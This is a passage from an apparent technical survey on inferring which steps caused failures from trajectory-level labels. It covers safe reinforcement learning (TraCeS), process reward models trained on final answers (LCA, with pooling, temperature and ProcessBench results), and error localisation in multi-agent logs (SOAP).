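Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated tasks, such as running under a speed limit or circling without leaving an area. Its average cost stayed below 25 on all 12. A simpler network that estimates each step's cost and a limit, without using the order of the steps, stayed below 25 on five. PPO-Lagrangian, an algorithm that is given the true costs, did so on seven, although it often earned more reward than TraCeS. On HalfCheetah, a running task, PPO-Lagrangian earned 3,008 and TraCeS earned 2,373.

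The method is meant to make 90 percent of trajectories acceptable, but the main tables don't give the share that were. It can miss that target even when the average is below the limit. On BallRun the average was 24.7, so quite a few individual trajectories probably exceeded the limit.

The labels in these experiments were also richer than one per trajectory. The simulator labelled a prefix every 20 steps on eight of the tasks and every five steps on the other four. A trajectory of 1,000 steps thus came with 50 labels. Because a violation is irreversible, these labels already show in which 20-step stretch the limit was passed. (A person labelling by hand could find the stretch with about six checks, by repeatedly halving the trajectory.)

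With 5,000 trajectories, each given a single label at the end, average cost was 16.6 on Ant and 6.2 on CarRun, but 26.6 on AntRun and 50.8 on HalfCheetah. A final label was therefore enough to learn acceptable behaviour on Ant and CarRun, but not on the other two tasks.

Low and colleagues also flipped some of the labels at random, using 1,000 trajectories with labelled prefixes. The table shows average cost, and the limit is again 25.

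| Task | No wrong labels | 5% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 16.3 | 15.9 | 24.4 | 17.2 |
| Hopper | 18.0 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 49.0 |
| AntRun | 23.0 | 21.0 | 18.8 | 25.8 |
| CarRun | 21.4 | 17.8 | 11.7 | 27.4 |

They conclude that the method is robust to moderate noise. This is fair for three of the tasks, but Hopper went well over the limit with only 5 percent of the labels wrong. On AntRun, staying safe at higher noise reduced the reward from 494 to 310. Still, a wrong label does much less damage here than in elimination or the integer program, where a single false "safe" label permanently marks every cell on the path as safe. Part of the reason may be that one wrong label among 50 on the same trajectory has little effect on the network's training. If so, the method would tolerate less noise with only one label per trajectory.

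In a small test, one person labelled trajectories by whether a simulated HalfCheetah fell within 150 steps. After training on 100 labelled trajectories, TraCeS kept it upright in 20 of 30 trials. RLSF, a method that learns costs but needs the limit specified in advance, kept it upright in 15, and the simpler network did so in 10.

The credits looked sensible on the four tasks where Low and colleagues compared them with the true costs. Steps with no true cost got less than their share of the blame, and steps around the moment of violation got more. However, the prefix labels had already narrowed down that moment, and the results for final labels cover only reward and cost, not the credits. Blame that peaks at the violation may also be misleading. If the limit is 25, the step that crosses it is no worse than the 25 unsafe steps before it. Low and colleagues say that the credits are signals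 for control and do not recover the hidden costs.

### Totals instead of verdicts

Labels that give a trajectory's total score make it easier to recover the value of each step, for the reasons given in the theory of long trajectories. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, combine such totals with steps whose value depends on the past:

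G = Σ_t R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), where h_{t+1} = δ(h_t, s_t, a_t).

G is the label, R is the value of a step, and h is a hidden memory that the rule δ updates after every step. The learner receives only the states, the actions and G. It must estimate R, δ and the starting memory together by making its predicted totals as close as possible to G.

In the Key task, an agent moves around a square for 100 steps. It earns 1 for each step it spends in a treasure zone after collecting a key from another zone. A trajectory with 30 such steps is labelled 30, whereas an OR would give it the same label as a trajectory with one.

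But the learner's record contains only the agent's position, not whether the agent has the key. Early and colleagues compared a network without memory with three versions of an *LSTM*, a network that carries memory from step to step. The figures are mean squared errors on the Key task.

| Model | Error on totals | Error on single steps |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 7.76 | 0.011 |
| LSTM that predicts only the total | 0.36 | 0.010 |
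| LSTM that predicts each step and adds up | 0.49 | 0.002 |
| The same, also given the current step directly | 0.39 | 0.001 |

The LSTM that predicts only the total was the best at predicting totals, but on single steps it was hardly better than the network without memory. It has no explicit step values, so Early and colleagues computed them afterwards as the change in the predicted total from one step to the next. The other two LSTMs also learn from totals alone, but they must produce a value for each step during training. Low and colleagues similarly make the credits part of training instead of computing them from a finished model.

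Here too, accurate step values may not show where a run went wrong. If an agent skips the key and then waits in the treasure zone, every step in its trajectory has a value of zero.

Early and colleagues also swapped labels between trajectories. On nearly every measure, the last model in the table outperformed the memoryless network with perfect labels until at least 30 percent of its own labels had been swapped. A program produced all the labels, and people would probably find it hard to give a trajectory an exact total.

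### Speeding or braking

The warehouse robot in the earlier example always brakes hard after driving too fast near a wall, and never at other times. The methods treat these two candidates for the unsafe state differently.

Chou and colleagues would keep speeding alone, braking alone and both together as possibilities, since all three fit the data, so neither kind of step would be guaranteed unsafe. SafeMIL would give both a high cost, since both are more common in rejected trajectories than in the rest. With only final labels, TraCeS could attribute the failure to either. A credit of 0.01 for speeding and 1 for braking has the same product as the reverse, so both fit the labels equally well, and the choice depends on the network's design and its random starting point.

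In this case, labelling a prefix that ends between the two steps would show which one made the trajectory unacceptable. If the trajectory was already unacceptable before the robot braked, braking can't be the cause. The same check can distinguish other steps that always occur together, if they occur in a fixed order.

If the robot always brakes after speeding, even a policy that avoids only braking is safe. Testing the policy alone therefore can't show whether the method identified the right step as unsafe, which matters to anyone who repairs the robot or fits weaker brakes.

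| Work | Compares the located states with the truth | Tests the resulting policy |
|---|---|---|
| Chou and colleagues | yes | no |
| Peng and Billard | yes | yes |
| Burnwal and colleagues | no | yes |
| Low and colleagues | on four tasks | yes |
| Early and colleagues | yes, as step values | yes |

Peng and Billard's results show that a policy with few violations can still have an inaccurate learned unsafe region. In one task, a robot arm has to reach a target without hitting tall cylinders. The policy broke the true constraint in only 0.47 percent of its steps, and the learned region covered 94 percent of the truly unsafe space, but only 48 percent of the learned region was truly unsafe. With a different way of steering the arm, violations fell to 0.15 percent of steps, but the truly unsafe share of the learned region also fell, to 42 percent.

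## Reasoning chains: a step checker trained on final answers

A simulator records which states are unsafe, but a chain of mathematical reasoning comes with only a final answer that a program can check. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia and colleagues use only that check to train a *process reward model*, a network that reads a solution and judges every step, whereas an outcome reward model gives the complete solution a single score. Developers use process reward models to choose among solutions, abandon bad ones early, and reward good steps when training a language model.

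*Monte Carlo estimation* is the usual way to get step labels from final answers. A language model finishes the solution several times from each step, and the step counts as correct if at least one attempt reaches the right answer. The label therefore depends on the model. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes errors in both directions. A capable model may correct a wrong step, so that the step is labelled correct, while a weak model may make later mistakes that cause a correct step to be labelled wrong. The labels matched human judgements for only 61 to 67 percent of steps, depending on the model.

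The method also takes a lot of compute. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) used about 23,000 GPU hours to label nearly a million steps this way. When they had two different models label the same solutions, the labels agreed on 79 percent of steps, and agreement was lower for longer solutions.

Jia and colleagues' method, LCA ("learnable credit assignment"), treats each solution as a bag and learns from the bag's label, without needing extra attempts.

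### Why the instances are prefixes

One of their test problems asks in how many ways 6 German, 5 French and 3 Italian delegates can sit in a row if each country's delegates sit together. The solution has four steps:

1. The three groups can be in 3! = 6 orders.
2. Within the groups, there are 720, 120 and 6 orders.
3. Multiplying these gives 6 × 518,400 = 3,104,400.
4. The answer is therefore 3,104,400.

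The product in step 3 should be 3,110,400. Step 4 only repeats the result, so nobody could judge it without seeing the earlier steps. LCA therefore uses prefixes as instances. A prefix is faulty (label 1) if it contains an error, so the labels of the four prefixes are 0, 0, 1, 1.

Prefix labels can only switch from correct to wrong, because a longer prefix includes everything in a shorter one. The switch marks the first error. A failed chain of four steps therefore has only four possible prefix labellings, one for each place where the first error could be, while the general model, which treats the steps as unrelated, allows 15.

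LCA doesn't force its predictions to follow this pattern. On the delegates problem, the trained checker gave the four prefixes error probabilities of 0.14, 0.07, 0.99 and 0.99. These dip slightly before they rise, but the jump is still in the right place.

### How max pooling collapsed

The last prefix is the complete solution, so it always has the same label as the run. A checker can therefore label every run correctly by judging the complete solution and calling every earlier prefix correct.

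Jia and colleagues saw this when they tried max pooling. They trained a checker on Math-Shepherd, a collection of 445,000 solutions, and looked at its predictions for 1,024 wrong ones. The predictions stayed close to zero until the last step and then rose sharply. During training, the checker at first got better at locating errors, then much worse as it in effect became an outcome reward model.

More data wouldn't have helped, because of masking. Whenever the third prefix is faulty, the fourth is too, so the third is never the only faulty instance. Predictions of 0, 0, 0, 1 and 0, 0, 1, 1 have the same maximum, so max pooling gives no reason to choose the second. Choosing it requires another rule, such as treating a prefix as faulty unless successful runs provide evidence against this. Elimination applied that rule to a finite list of step types.

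### A softer maximum

LCA replaces the maximum with *softmax-weighted-sum pooling*. If p₁ to p_T are the predicted error probabilities of the prefixes, the prediction for the run is

p̂ = w₁p₁ + … + w_T p_T, where w_t = exp(p_t/α) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/α).

The weights add up to 1, and prefixes with higher predictions get more weight. The weights are computed directly from the predictions, whereas attention pooling learns them separately. The *temperature* α controls how unequal the weights are. As α approaches zero, p̂ approaches the maximum of the predictions, and for very large α it approaches their mean.

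For the delegates problem, the weights on the four prefixes at α = 1 are 0.15, 0.14, 0.35 and 0.35, which gives p̂ = 0.73. At α = 0.2, the last two prefixes get nearly all the weight and p̂ is 0.98. Using the maximum instead would give 0.99, and using the mean would give 0.55.

The next table shows why this helps against the collapse. It gives p̂ for three ways of labelling the same four prefixes.

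| Predictions | Max pooling | α = 0.2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1 (collapsed) | 1 | 0.980 | 0.475 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 (true) | 1 | 0.993 | 0.731 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 (all faulty) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Training minimises −ln p̂ for a failed run and −ln(1 − p̂) for a successful one. On this failed run the true labels have a lower loss than the collapsed ones, which breaks the tie. But calling every prefix faulty has the lowest loss, and only successful runs prevent it. If other solutions begin with the same two correct steps and reach the right answer, a high prediction for those steps raises the loss on those solutions.

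A higher temperature therefore pushes training more strongly to mark all the faulty prefixes, but also to mark the correct ones that came before them. In Jia and colleagues' tests, raising α improved results on hard problems, whose solutions contain many errors, and worsened them on easy ones.

### Stopping gradients through the weights

A network learns by changing each prediction according to its effect on the loss. Here a prediction affects p̂ both through its own value and through the weights. The combined effect is

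∂p̂/∂pᵢ = (wᵢ/α)(α + pᵢ − p̂).

This is negative if pᵢ is more than α below p̂. Suppose that early in training the four predictions are 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, and α is 0.2, so p̂ is about 0.85. The third prefix contains the error, but 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.85 is negative, so training on this failed run would lower that prefix's prediction and raise the last one's. An early mistake about which prefix is responsible can therefore reinforce itself, as in MI-SVM.

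LCA avoids this by treating the weights as constants when it computes the gradient. The effect of pᵢ is then just wᵢ, which is always positive. A failed run raises the predictions for all its prefixes, in proportion to their weights, and a successful run lowers them all. In a test with α = 0.2, this change improved the average score for locating errors from 62.46 to 64.31. (The score is an F1, explained below.)

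### When the best fit is the true labelling

Jia and colleagues prove that, for a small enough α, only the true labels minimise the average loss, except possibly on prefixes that have no chance of occurring. They also prove that if the losses of a sequence of checkers approach this minimum, the checkers' predictions approach the true labels. Neither theorem requires the steps to be independent.

They do require the standard assumption and a limit M such that, for any set of correct prefixes, failed runs containing at least one of them are at most M times as common as successful runs containing at least one.

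For a single correct prefix, this has a simple meaning. Let s be the probability that a run succeeds, given that it starts with that prefix. Failed runs with this start are then (1 − s)/s times as common as successful ones. Setting this to be at most M gives

s ≥ 1/(1 + M).

If M is 19, the model that wrote the solutions must have at least a 5 percent chance of finishing correctly from every correct prefix. Doran and Ray's condition is similar, with γ in place of 1/(1 + M).

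The proof compares how much wrongly marking a correct prefix as faulty can reduce the loss on failed runs with how much it increases the loss on successful ones. Suppose solutions have at most ten steps and α = 0.05. On a failed run where the faulty prefixes already have a prediction of 1, raising the prediction for a correct prefix from 0 to a middling value lowers p̂, because it takes weight away from the faulty prefixes. It therefore increases the loss on both failed and successful runs. Only a prediction close to 1 can reduce the loss on a failed run, and by no more than 0.057. The same prediction adds at least 1.83 to the loss on a successful run, so one successful run outweighs 32 failed ones.

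At α = 0.2, the same calculation allows fewer than two failed runs for each successful one, so the proof would require a success rate of at least 36 percent from every correct prefix. For M = 19, it requires α below about 0.07. The proof does not cover α of 0.5 or more for any M. These conditions are sufficient but may be stricter than necessary. They still matter because Jia and colleagues' main experiments used α = 1, which is outside the range the proof covers.

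### Hard problems and small margins

On a hard problem, a model may take a good first step and still almost never reach the answer. If it finishes correctly from there once in a thousand attempts, M must be at least 999. For ten-step solutions, the proof then requires α to be below about 0.004. At that temperature, the pooling is almost the same as taking the maximum, which is the rule that collapsed.

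The labels may also contain no direct evidence that the first step is correct, because there is a 94 percent chance that 64 attempts from that step all fail. Collecting far more attempts would eventually provide some evidence, but it wouldn't change M, which depends on the model and the problem. A checker might still judge the step correctly if it has learned to recognize sound steps from easier problems. That is plausible for a network built on a language model, but the theorems don't establish it.

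They also describe only the best possible fit to an unlimited supply of runs. They don't specify how many solutions would be enough or, as Jia and colleagues point out, show that training reaches the minimum. Stopping the gradients widens this gap in one respect, because with constant weights every failed run pushes its correct prefixes up, even when the full gradient would have pushed them down.

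The true labels may also have only a slightly lower loss than the collapsed predictions. At α = 0.05, the loss for the delegates problem is about 2 billionths with the true labels and about 6 billionths with the collapsed predictions. The true labelling is still the unique minimum in theory, but a difference this small could hardly affect training. So when LCA works at a low temperature, the reason is probably the path that training takes towards the minimum.

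### Locating the first error

The main test was ProcessBench, a collection of 3,400 solutions in which people marked the first error or found none. The problems come from GSM8K (school level), MATH (harder), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (competition level). A checker has to identify the step with the first error in a wrong solution and report no error in a correct one. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on wrong solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so a checker can't score well by always reporting an error or never reporting one.

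Jia and colleagues trained LCA and five rival methods that also start from final answers. The two base language models were a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics and a general 3-billion-parameter model. The table compares LCA with the best rival on each part.

| Part | LCA, 7B | Best rival, 7B | LCA, 3B | Best rival, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 65.7 | 60.6 | 48.4 | 54.8 |
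| MATH | 48.7 | 43.9 | 42.1 | 38.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 26.2 | 28.5 | 30.3 | 22.2 |
| Omni-MATH | 19.9 | 25.1 | 29.4 | 27.9 |
| Average | 40.2 | 38.1 | 37.6 | 30.9 |

LCA had the best average with both base models, by a small margin with the 7B model and a clear margin with the 3B model. It scored below another method on both competition sets with the 7B model and on the easiest set with the 3B model. The other methods in the last row are PQM, which learns to rank steps using Monte Carlo labels, and ImplicitPRM, which learns a score for the whole solution and splits it into a sum over steps.

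The scores for locating errors are still low. The 7B checker located the first error in 51.2 percent of the wrong solutions on GSM8K but only 11.3 percent on Omni-MATH, where it passed 84.6 percent of the correct ones. This drop is not clear evidence of an effect of the limit M, because M concerns the solutions used for training, while these problems were used for testing, and harder problems are harder to check for any method.

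Checkers trained on corrected or filtered labels do much better. Xie and colleagues used a language model to spot attempts that had succeeded only by repairing an earlier error, then corrected the remaining labels over several rounds of training. Their 7B checker averaged 57.4. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, whose developers had also filtered their automatic labels, scored 73.5 in the same comparison.

LCA isn't entirely free of step labels either, because Jia and colleagues used them to choose its temperature. They tried 20 values from 0.1 to 2.0 and kept 1.0, which located errors best on the MATH part of ProcessBench. They explain that the final answers in their training data can't show which temperature locates errors best. Three of the competing methods also had a threshold chosen on MATH. Without MATH, LCA scores 37.3 on the 7B model and PQM scores 36.2. The 3B result is better evidence because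 the temperature was chosen using the 7B model.

In later experiments, the best temperature was 0.2 on one data set and 0.03 on another. A developer with a new kind of task would therefore need at least a small set of solutions with marked steps to choose the temperature.

### Choosing a good solution is easier

A checker can also pick the best of several solutions to the same problem. LCA multiplied the step scores within each solution and chose the solution with the highest product. Averaged over three language models and 8, 32 or 64 solutions per problem, its choice was right 55.2 percent of the time, compared with 50.2 percent for the most common answer and 54.2 percent for the best rival checker.

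Choosing among solutions requires much less knowledge of where the errors are. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) had ten existing and newly trained checkers choose among eight solutions on three sets of problems. Their average accuracies all fell between 60.0 and 60.8 percent. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B averaged 60.6 percent and Math-Shepherd's own checker averaged 60.4 percent. On ProcessBench, however, the Qwen checker averages 73.5 and Math-Shepherd's 31.5. A developer who compared the two only by the solutions they chose would not see that the Qwen checker locates errors far better.

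### Labels that satisfy the assumption

To compare pooling rules fairly, Jia and colleagues wanted run labels that obeyed the standard assumption exactly. They took PRM800K, a collection of solutions in which human annotators had marked the first error. They labelled a solution as failed if it contained any error, then discarded the step labels. The final set had 30,000 solutions, half of them with errors, and the base model had 4 billion parameters.

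With a temperature of α = 0.2, softmax-weighted-sum pooling averaged 64.31 on ProcessBench, close to the score of a checker trained on the original step labels. Higher and lower temperatures did worse. The method also beat attention pooling, conjunctive pooling, and mean pooling of either predictions or embeddings. Conjunctive pooling satisfies Jang and Kwon's condition for learning about instances, so that condition wasn't enough to identify the best pooling rule here.

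The score is far above the 40.2 of the main experiment, despite a smaller base model and fewer than a tenth as many solutions. Human labels may account for much of the difference, but the base model is also newer, so we can't tell from these two experiments how much accuracy is lost by training on final answers instead of human labels.

Jia and colleagues also ran a test beyond mathematics, using MMLU-Pro-CoT, which contains reasoning about questions in 14 fields, including law, physics and psychology, with a label for every step. They again turned the step labels into run labels, for about 67,000 training examples. They chose a temperature of 0.03 using separate examples with step labels.

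| Training labels | Accuracy, chains with an error | Accuracy, chains without | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 77.09% | 36.40% | 49.45 |
| Whole run only | 75.60% | 33.07% | 46.01 |

The checker trained on final answers therefore achieved most of what the one trained on step labels did. But both wrongly flagged an error in about two thirds of the chains that had no errors, so the small gap between them is better evidence about the value of step labels than about how useful either checker would be.

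### Right answers from wrong steps

The label usually comes from the final answer, and a solution can reach the right answer despite an error. Two mistakes may cancel out, or a false claim may not affect the result. The run is then labelled successful even though it contains a faulty step, which the standard assumption rules out.

Jia and colleagues simulated such cases with the PRM800K data by replacing a share of the correct solutions with wrong ones and keeping the label "correct".

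| Correct solutions replaced | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 64.31 |
| 5% | 62.43 |
| 10% | 62.42 |
| 15% | 62.81 |
| 20% | 61.95 |

The loss was under 2.4 points even at 20 percent, probably because five out of six wrong solutions still had the right label. About 15,000 were labelled "failed" and 3,000 "correct". With these labels, a checker that estimates probabilities can still give a wrong step a probability of error well above one half.

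Real lucky answers may be less evenly spread across kinds of error. Suppose a certain kind of error, such as forgetting to rule out a negative solution, leaves the final answer unchanged four times out of five. Most runs with that error would then be successful, and a checker trained on final answers should learn to treat it as harmless. The experiment doesn't test this, because the kind of error in its replacement solutions had no link to the label. Treating the error as harmless would be roughly right if the checker is meant to predict final answers, but wrong if it is meant to mark mistakes as a teacher would.

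### Chains that backtrack

Newer language models often go back and correct an error partway through a solution. A prefix that ends just after the error is wrong, but a longer one that includes the correction may be fine. The prefix labels can then go from 0 (correct) to 1 (wrong) and back to 0, so a successful run may contain faulty prefixes.

Checkers built for simpler chains handle repaired errors badly. Yang and colleagues compared right-answer solutions in which every step was correct with ones in which the model had made an error and repaired it. The table shows how often three existing checkers accepted each kind.

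| Checker | No errors | Repaired errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Math-Shepherd | 79% | 27% |
| Skywork | 93% | 59% |

Yang and colleagues dealt with this by changing the labels. They had a language model judge each step under two rules: a step that builds on an earlier error is wrong, and a step that corrects the error or starts a sound new approach is right. The checker they trained on these labels reached a step-level F1 of 0.83, against 0.77 for the best existing one. But the language model read each step to label it, so the result doesn't show whether final answers alone would have been enough to train the checker.

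Jia and colleagues suggest a way to keep final answers as the only labels. At each point, one would graph the claims the solution currently relies on, with arrows from each claim to those that follow from it, and remove any claim that has been withdrawn. One would then write out the remaining claims in order, as if the solution had never gone wrong, and give this text to the ordinary checker. If the error probability falls after a step, that step repaired something. They haven't tested the idea, and it depends on a person or program correctly identifying which claims have been withdrawn.

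Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, instead build repair into the pooling. Their network predicts two probabilities for each step t. One, bₜ, is the chance that the step breaks a valid chain, and the other, rₜ, is the chance that it repairs a broken one. If vₜ is the probability that the chain is valid after step t, then v₀ = 1 and

vₜ = vₜ₋₁(1 − bₜ) + (1 − vₜ₋₁)rₜ.

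Suppose step 3 breaks the chain with probability 0.9 and step 5 repairs it with probability 0.8, while the other steps do neither. The probability that the chain is valid falls from 1 to 0.1 at step 3, then rises to 0.82 at step 5. If no step can repair the chain, the final probability is the product of 1 − bₜ over all steps, where bₜ is the probability that step t breaks the chain. This is the same noisy-OR form that TraCeS uses for robots.

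Allowing repair makes the labels less informative, because a right answer may mean either that nothing went wrong or that a later step fixed an error. Gan and colleagues therefore combine final answers with a fifth of PRM800K's human step labels. The table shows their results when they left out parts of the method. The middle column is the accuracy of the solutions chosen from among 8 to 128 candidates.

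| Version | Choosing a solution | F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 74.4% | 65.8 |
| Final answers only | 74.2% | 56.2 |
| Step labels only | 72.0% | 58.3 |
| No repair | 73.6% | 64.5 |

Leaving out the step labels made almost no difference to choosing a solution, but it lowered the score for locating errors by 9.6 points. Repair added only 1.3 points on ProcessBench. That may understate its value, since the benchmark scores only the location of the first error, not what happens afterwards.

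Gan and colleagues also measured how much the state before a step affects the state after it. This factor, 1 − bₜ − rₜ, had a median of 0.09. The final label's influence on an earlier step is multiplied by this factor at every step in between, so with typical values a label three steps later has less than a thousandth of its original influence. Emadi describes the same kind of fading for production lines. Some steps had much larger factors, though, and final answers helped with earlier steps. When Gan and colleagues prevented the final labels from training the checker on earlier steps, the F1 score fell from 65.8 to 61.8.

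### A checker trained without any labels

Gadetsky and colleagues trained a checker without step labels or final answers. They assumed that a language model already has some ability to recognise a wrong step. After each step of a solution, they inserted a plus or minus sign and read the probability the model gave to that sign.

Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6 to a plus sign after each of the four steps of the delegates problem. If the first error is in step 3, the signs are plus, plus, minus, with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.57. If there is no error, all four signs are plus, with a probability of 0.15, so an error in step 3 is a better guess than no error. The method uses the logarithms of these products and scores about 13 solutions together, so that the signs on earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones. It then trains a checker to choose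 error positions with high joint scores.

This objective also allowed shortcuts. The joint score could become very high if every solution was marked as having its error in the first step, or if none was marked as having an error, because the language model continued the pattern. Gadetsky and colleagues added a penalty that applies when more than about three quarters of the positions in a group are at these two extremes.

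With a general model of 14 billion parameters, the checker scored 58.3, 52.6, 42.7 and 39.8 on the four parts of ProcessBench, an average of 48.4. Without the training, the same model averaged 37.2 when scoring one solution at a time. The comparison shows that a checker's ability to locate errors can come from its base model. It doesn't show that final answers are useless, because LCA's 40.2 came from a model half the size.

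The same may be partly true of LCA. When researchers prompted its 7B base model to find the errors, the model averaged 19.9, about half of LCA's score. Training on final answers helped, but it may have either taught the network which steps are wrong or drawn out an existing ability to recognize them. Training the same network with the final-answer labels shuffled would help to separate the two explanations. The difference matters for less familiar tasks, where a language model may be much worse at recognizing faulty steps than it is in school mathematics.

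## Agent logs: locating the error from failed runs alone

A developer can usually collect both right and wrong solutions to a mathematics problem, but may have only failed runs from an agent working on difficult tasks. Successful runs can be scarce, someone has to verify them, and a collection of them may go out of date as the agent and its tasks change. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues therefore developed SOAP, which tries to locate the decisive error using only failed runs whose steps are unlabelled.

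### When every run fails

Under the standard assumption, failed runs alone provide almost no information about which steps are faulty, because any set of failures is consistent with every step being faulty. Showing that a type of step is not faulty requires a successful run that contains it.

Suppose the observer of the five example runs had seen only the two failures, one with steps A, B, D and E and the other with C, D, E and F. Of the 64 possible sets of faulty types, 57 would still fit, whereas all five runs together left only one. More failures wouldn't help much. If D is the only fault, it occurs in every failed run, so the 32 sets that include D will fit any number of failures.

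Preferring the smallest explanation doesn't solve the problem either, because D or E alone could explain both failures. Another failed run without E would rule out E as the only fault, but no failed run could rule out a harmless step that the agent takes in every run, such as reading the task.

When every run failed, a learner can fit the labels perfectly by always predicting failure, as in Sabato and Tishby's counterexample. But a log also contains the text of the steps, which a method can use to locate the error if it assumes something about what ordinary steps look like.

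### A mixture of two kinds of step

SOAP treats the steps of failed runs as a mixture:

P = (1 − φ)P_ord + φP_err.

P is the distribution of all steps, P_ord that of ordinary steps, and P_err that of failure-related steps, meaning the decisive error and any later steps it affects. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues don't know the share φ of failure-related steps but assume it is small.

The equation alone doesn't determine which steps are related to the failure. It would hold exactly if P_err were the distribution of any tenth of the steps, such as the longest ones, and φ were 0.1. SOAP also needs ordinary steps to be more similar to one another than to failure-related steps.

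Failure-related steps may not be rare. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested SOAP on Who&When, Correct-Error and TraceElephant, three collections of failed runs in which the decisive error is known. Judging by the average run length and the average position of the decisive error in each part of these collections, 53 to 71 percent of steps come at or after that error. The error won't have affected all of them, but if it affected most, the failure-related steps would be the majority.

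### From steps to scores

SOAP first passes each run through a language model, which needs no special training and can differ from the model that controlled the agent. The experiments described here used Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters. For each step, SOAP takes the model's internal *representation*, a list of 4,096 numbers, averaged over the step's tokens (words and parts of words).

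These lists become the rows of a matrix R, with one row for every step of every reference run. A *singular value decomposition*,

R = UΣVᵀ,

then finds a series of directions, which are the columns of V. A step's *projection* on a direction measures how far its representation extends that way. The first direction is the one that makes the squared projections of all the steps add up to the most. Each later one does the same among the directions at right angles to those before it. Σ records the strength of each direction, and U records how much of each direction goes into each step.

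The leading directions may mostly capture what nearly all steps share, such as the format of the log, and the last ones may capture irrelevant variation. SOAP therefore uses a *band*, a block of neighbouring directions chosen from the first 20. If q is the average of a step's squared projections on the directions in the band, the step's score is

S = 1/(q + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The lower the projections, the higher the score and the more suspect the step.

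Suppose every step has a projection of 9 on the first direction. On the second, ordinary steps have a projection of 3 and a wrong click has a projection of 1. If the band contains only the first direction, every step scores 1/81. If it contains only the second, ordinary steps score 1/9 and the wrong click scores 1. If it contains both, ordinary steps score 1/45 and the wrong click scores 1/41, so the difference nearly disappears.

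The choice of band greatly affected accuracy. Who&When has 126 algorithm-generated runs of about 9 steps each and 58 hand-crafted runs of about 52. On the shorter runs, the chosen band gave the decisive error the highest score 39.2 percent of the time, while using all 20 directions did so only 12.2 percent of the time, no better than guessing.

This fits a finding in *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They compared decisive errors with other steps, using text embeddings and a language model's last-layer representations, and found that neither separated the two well. In both, the decisive error looked much like the step before it and the rest of its run. They then trained a network on runs with marked errors to bring out the difference. SOAP instead depends on finding the few directions in which the difference already shows.

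### The wrong click and what follows it

In the run with the wrong click at step 12, the click may look ordinary, while the failed recovery attempts after it look unusual. A method that scores each step separately may therefore mark one of those later steps as the error. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues call this *downstream contamination*.

The diagnostic method in *TrajAudit* shows the same tendency on coding agents. When it picked the wrong step, that step came after the true error 81 percent of the time, with an average delay of 14.5 steps. It found only 19 to 26 percent of errors in the first fifth of a run, depending on the language model, compared with 54 to 57 percent of those near the middle. An early error often produces no visible change from correct to incorrect behaviour.

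A bag can't represent this problem, because it has no order. Suppose the agent had instead wandered onto an irrelevant page first and clicked the wrong link while trying to get back. The bag would be the same, but the decisive error would be a different step. (Prefixes preserve the order, which is why they can mark the first error in a chain of reasoning.)

### Passing evidence back

SOAP restores the order by estimating how much each step depends on earlier ones. When a language model reads a token, it assigns *attention* weights to the tokens before it, which control how much each one contributes to the new representation. SOAP adds up the attention that a typical token of step t gives to all the tokens of step i. For each step t it keeps only the earlier steps with the largest totals, and rescales these totals to add up to 1. If w_{i,t} is the result, the evidence passed back to step i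 is

B_i = Σ_{t>i} w_{i,t}S_t / Σ_{t>i} w_{i,t}.

B_i is a weighted average of the scores of the later steps that depend on step i. The final score is S_i + γB_i, where γ sets the strength of the correction. SOAP identifies the step with the highest final score as the error.

In one run, the agents had to find out which command someone clicked in a video. At step 1, an agent submitted code that looped over the results of a search, but the search had returned nothing, and step 2 is the resulting crash message. The crash message originally had the highest score, 21.64 thousandths, and the faulty code had 17.44. With γ = 0.6, the correction added 0.6 × 21.64 = 12.98 to the code's score, raising it to 30.42. Nothing was added to the crash message's score from later steps, so it stayed at 21.64. The correction therefore ranked the faulty code first, but only narrowly, because the score of a harmless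 request at step 3 rose to 28.63 in the same way.

Another run, which ended at step 73, was meant to find the cheapest way to mail a DVD to Colombia. At step 8, an agent ignored an instruction to look up DHL's prices and opened a FedEx form, which showed no price. The agents recorded FedEx as finished and spent the rest of the run repeating themselves without making progress. The final step, another search, originally had the highest score, 2.65. The correction raised step 8's score from 2.59 to 2.74 but did not raise the final step's score, because no step came after it.

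Each step passes back only its original score, so evidence moves back only one link in a chain of dependent steps. The attention weights also come from the model that reads the log, so they show which earlier steps that model used. The agent may have based its decisions on different steps.

The correction helped most on the short runs of Who&When, where accuracy rose from 39.2 to 47.6 percent. Elsewhere it added between 0.4 and 2.3 points. On the long runs it added 1.1 points, or one more correct answer in 87 attempts. This small gain is surprising because long runs leave more room for contamination. On Correct-Error, a simple penalty for later steps did about as well as attention, scoring 61.6 percent compared with attention's 61.8.

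### How often SOAP found the error

The table shows how often each method picked exactly the right step. ErrorProbe (*Towards Self-Improving Error Diagnosis in Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026) was the strongest competing method overall. It prompts a language model to analyse the log and then check the diagnosis.

| Test data | Runs | Average steps | SOAP | Best rival, same model | ErrorProbe with GPT-4o |
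|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, algorithm-generated | 126 | 9 | 47.6% | 39.7% | 38.6% |
| Who&When, hand-crafted | 58 | 52 | 34.5% | 21.8% | 21.8% |
| Correct-Error | 2,226 | 10 | 61.8% | 59.9% | 59.5% |
| TraceElephant, CaptainAgent | 85 | 21 | 35.7% | 23.3% | 27.1% |
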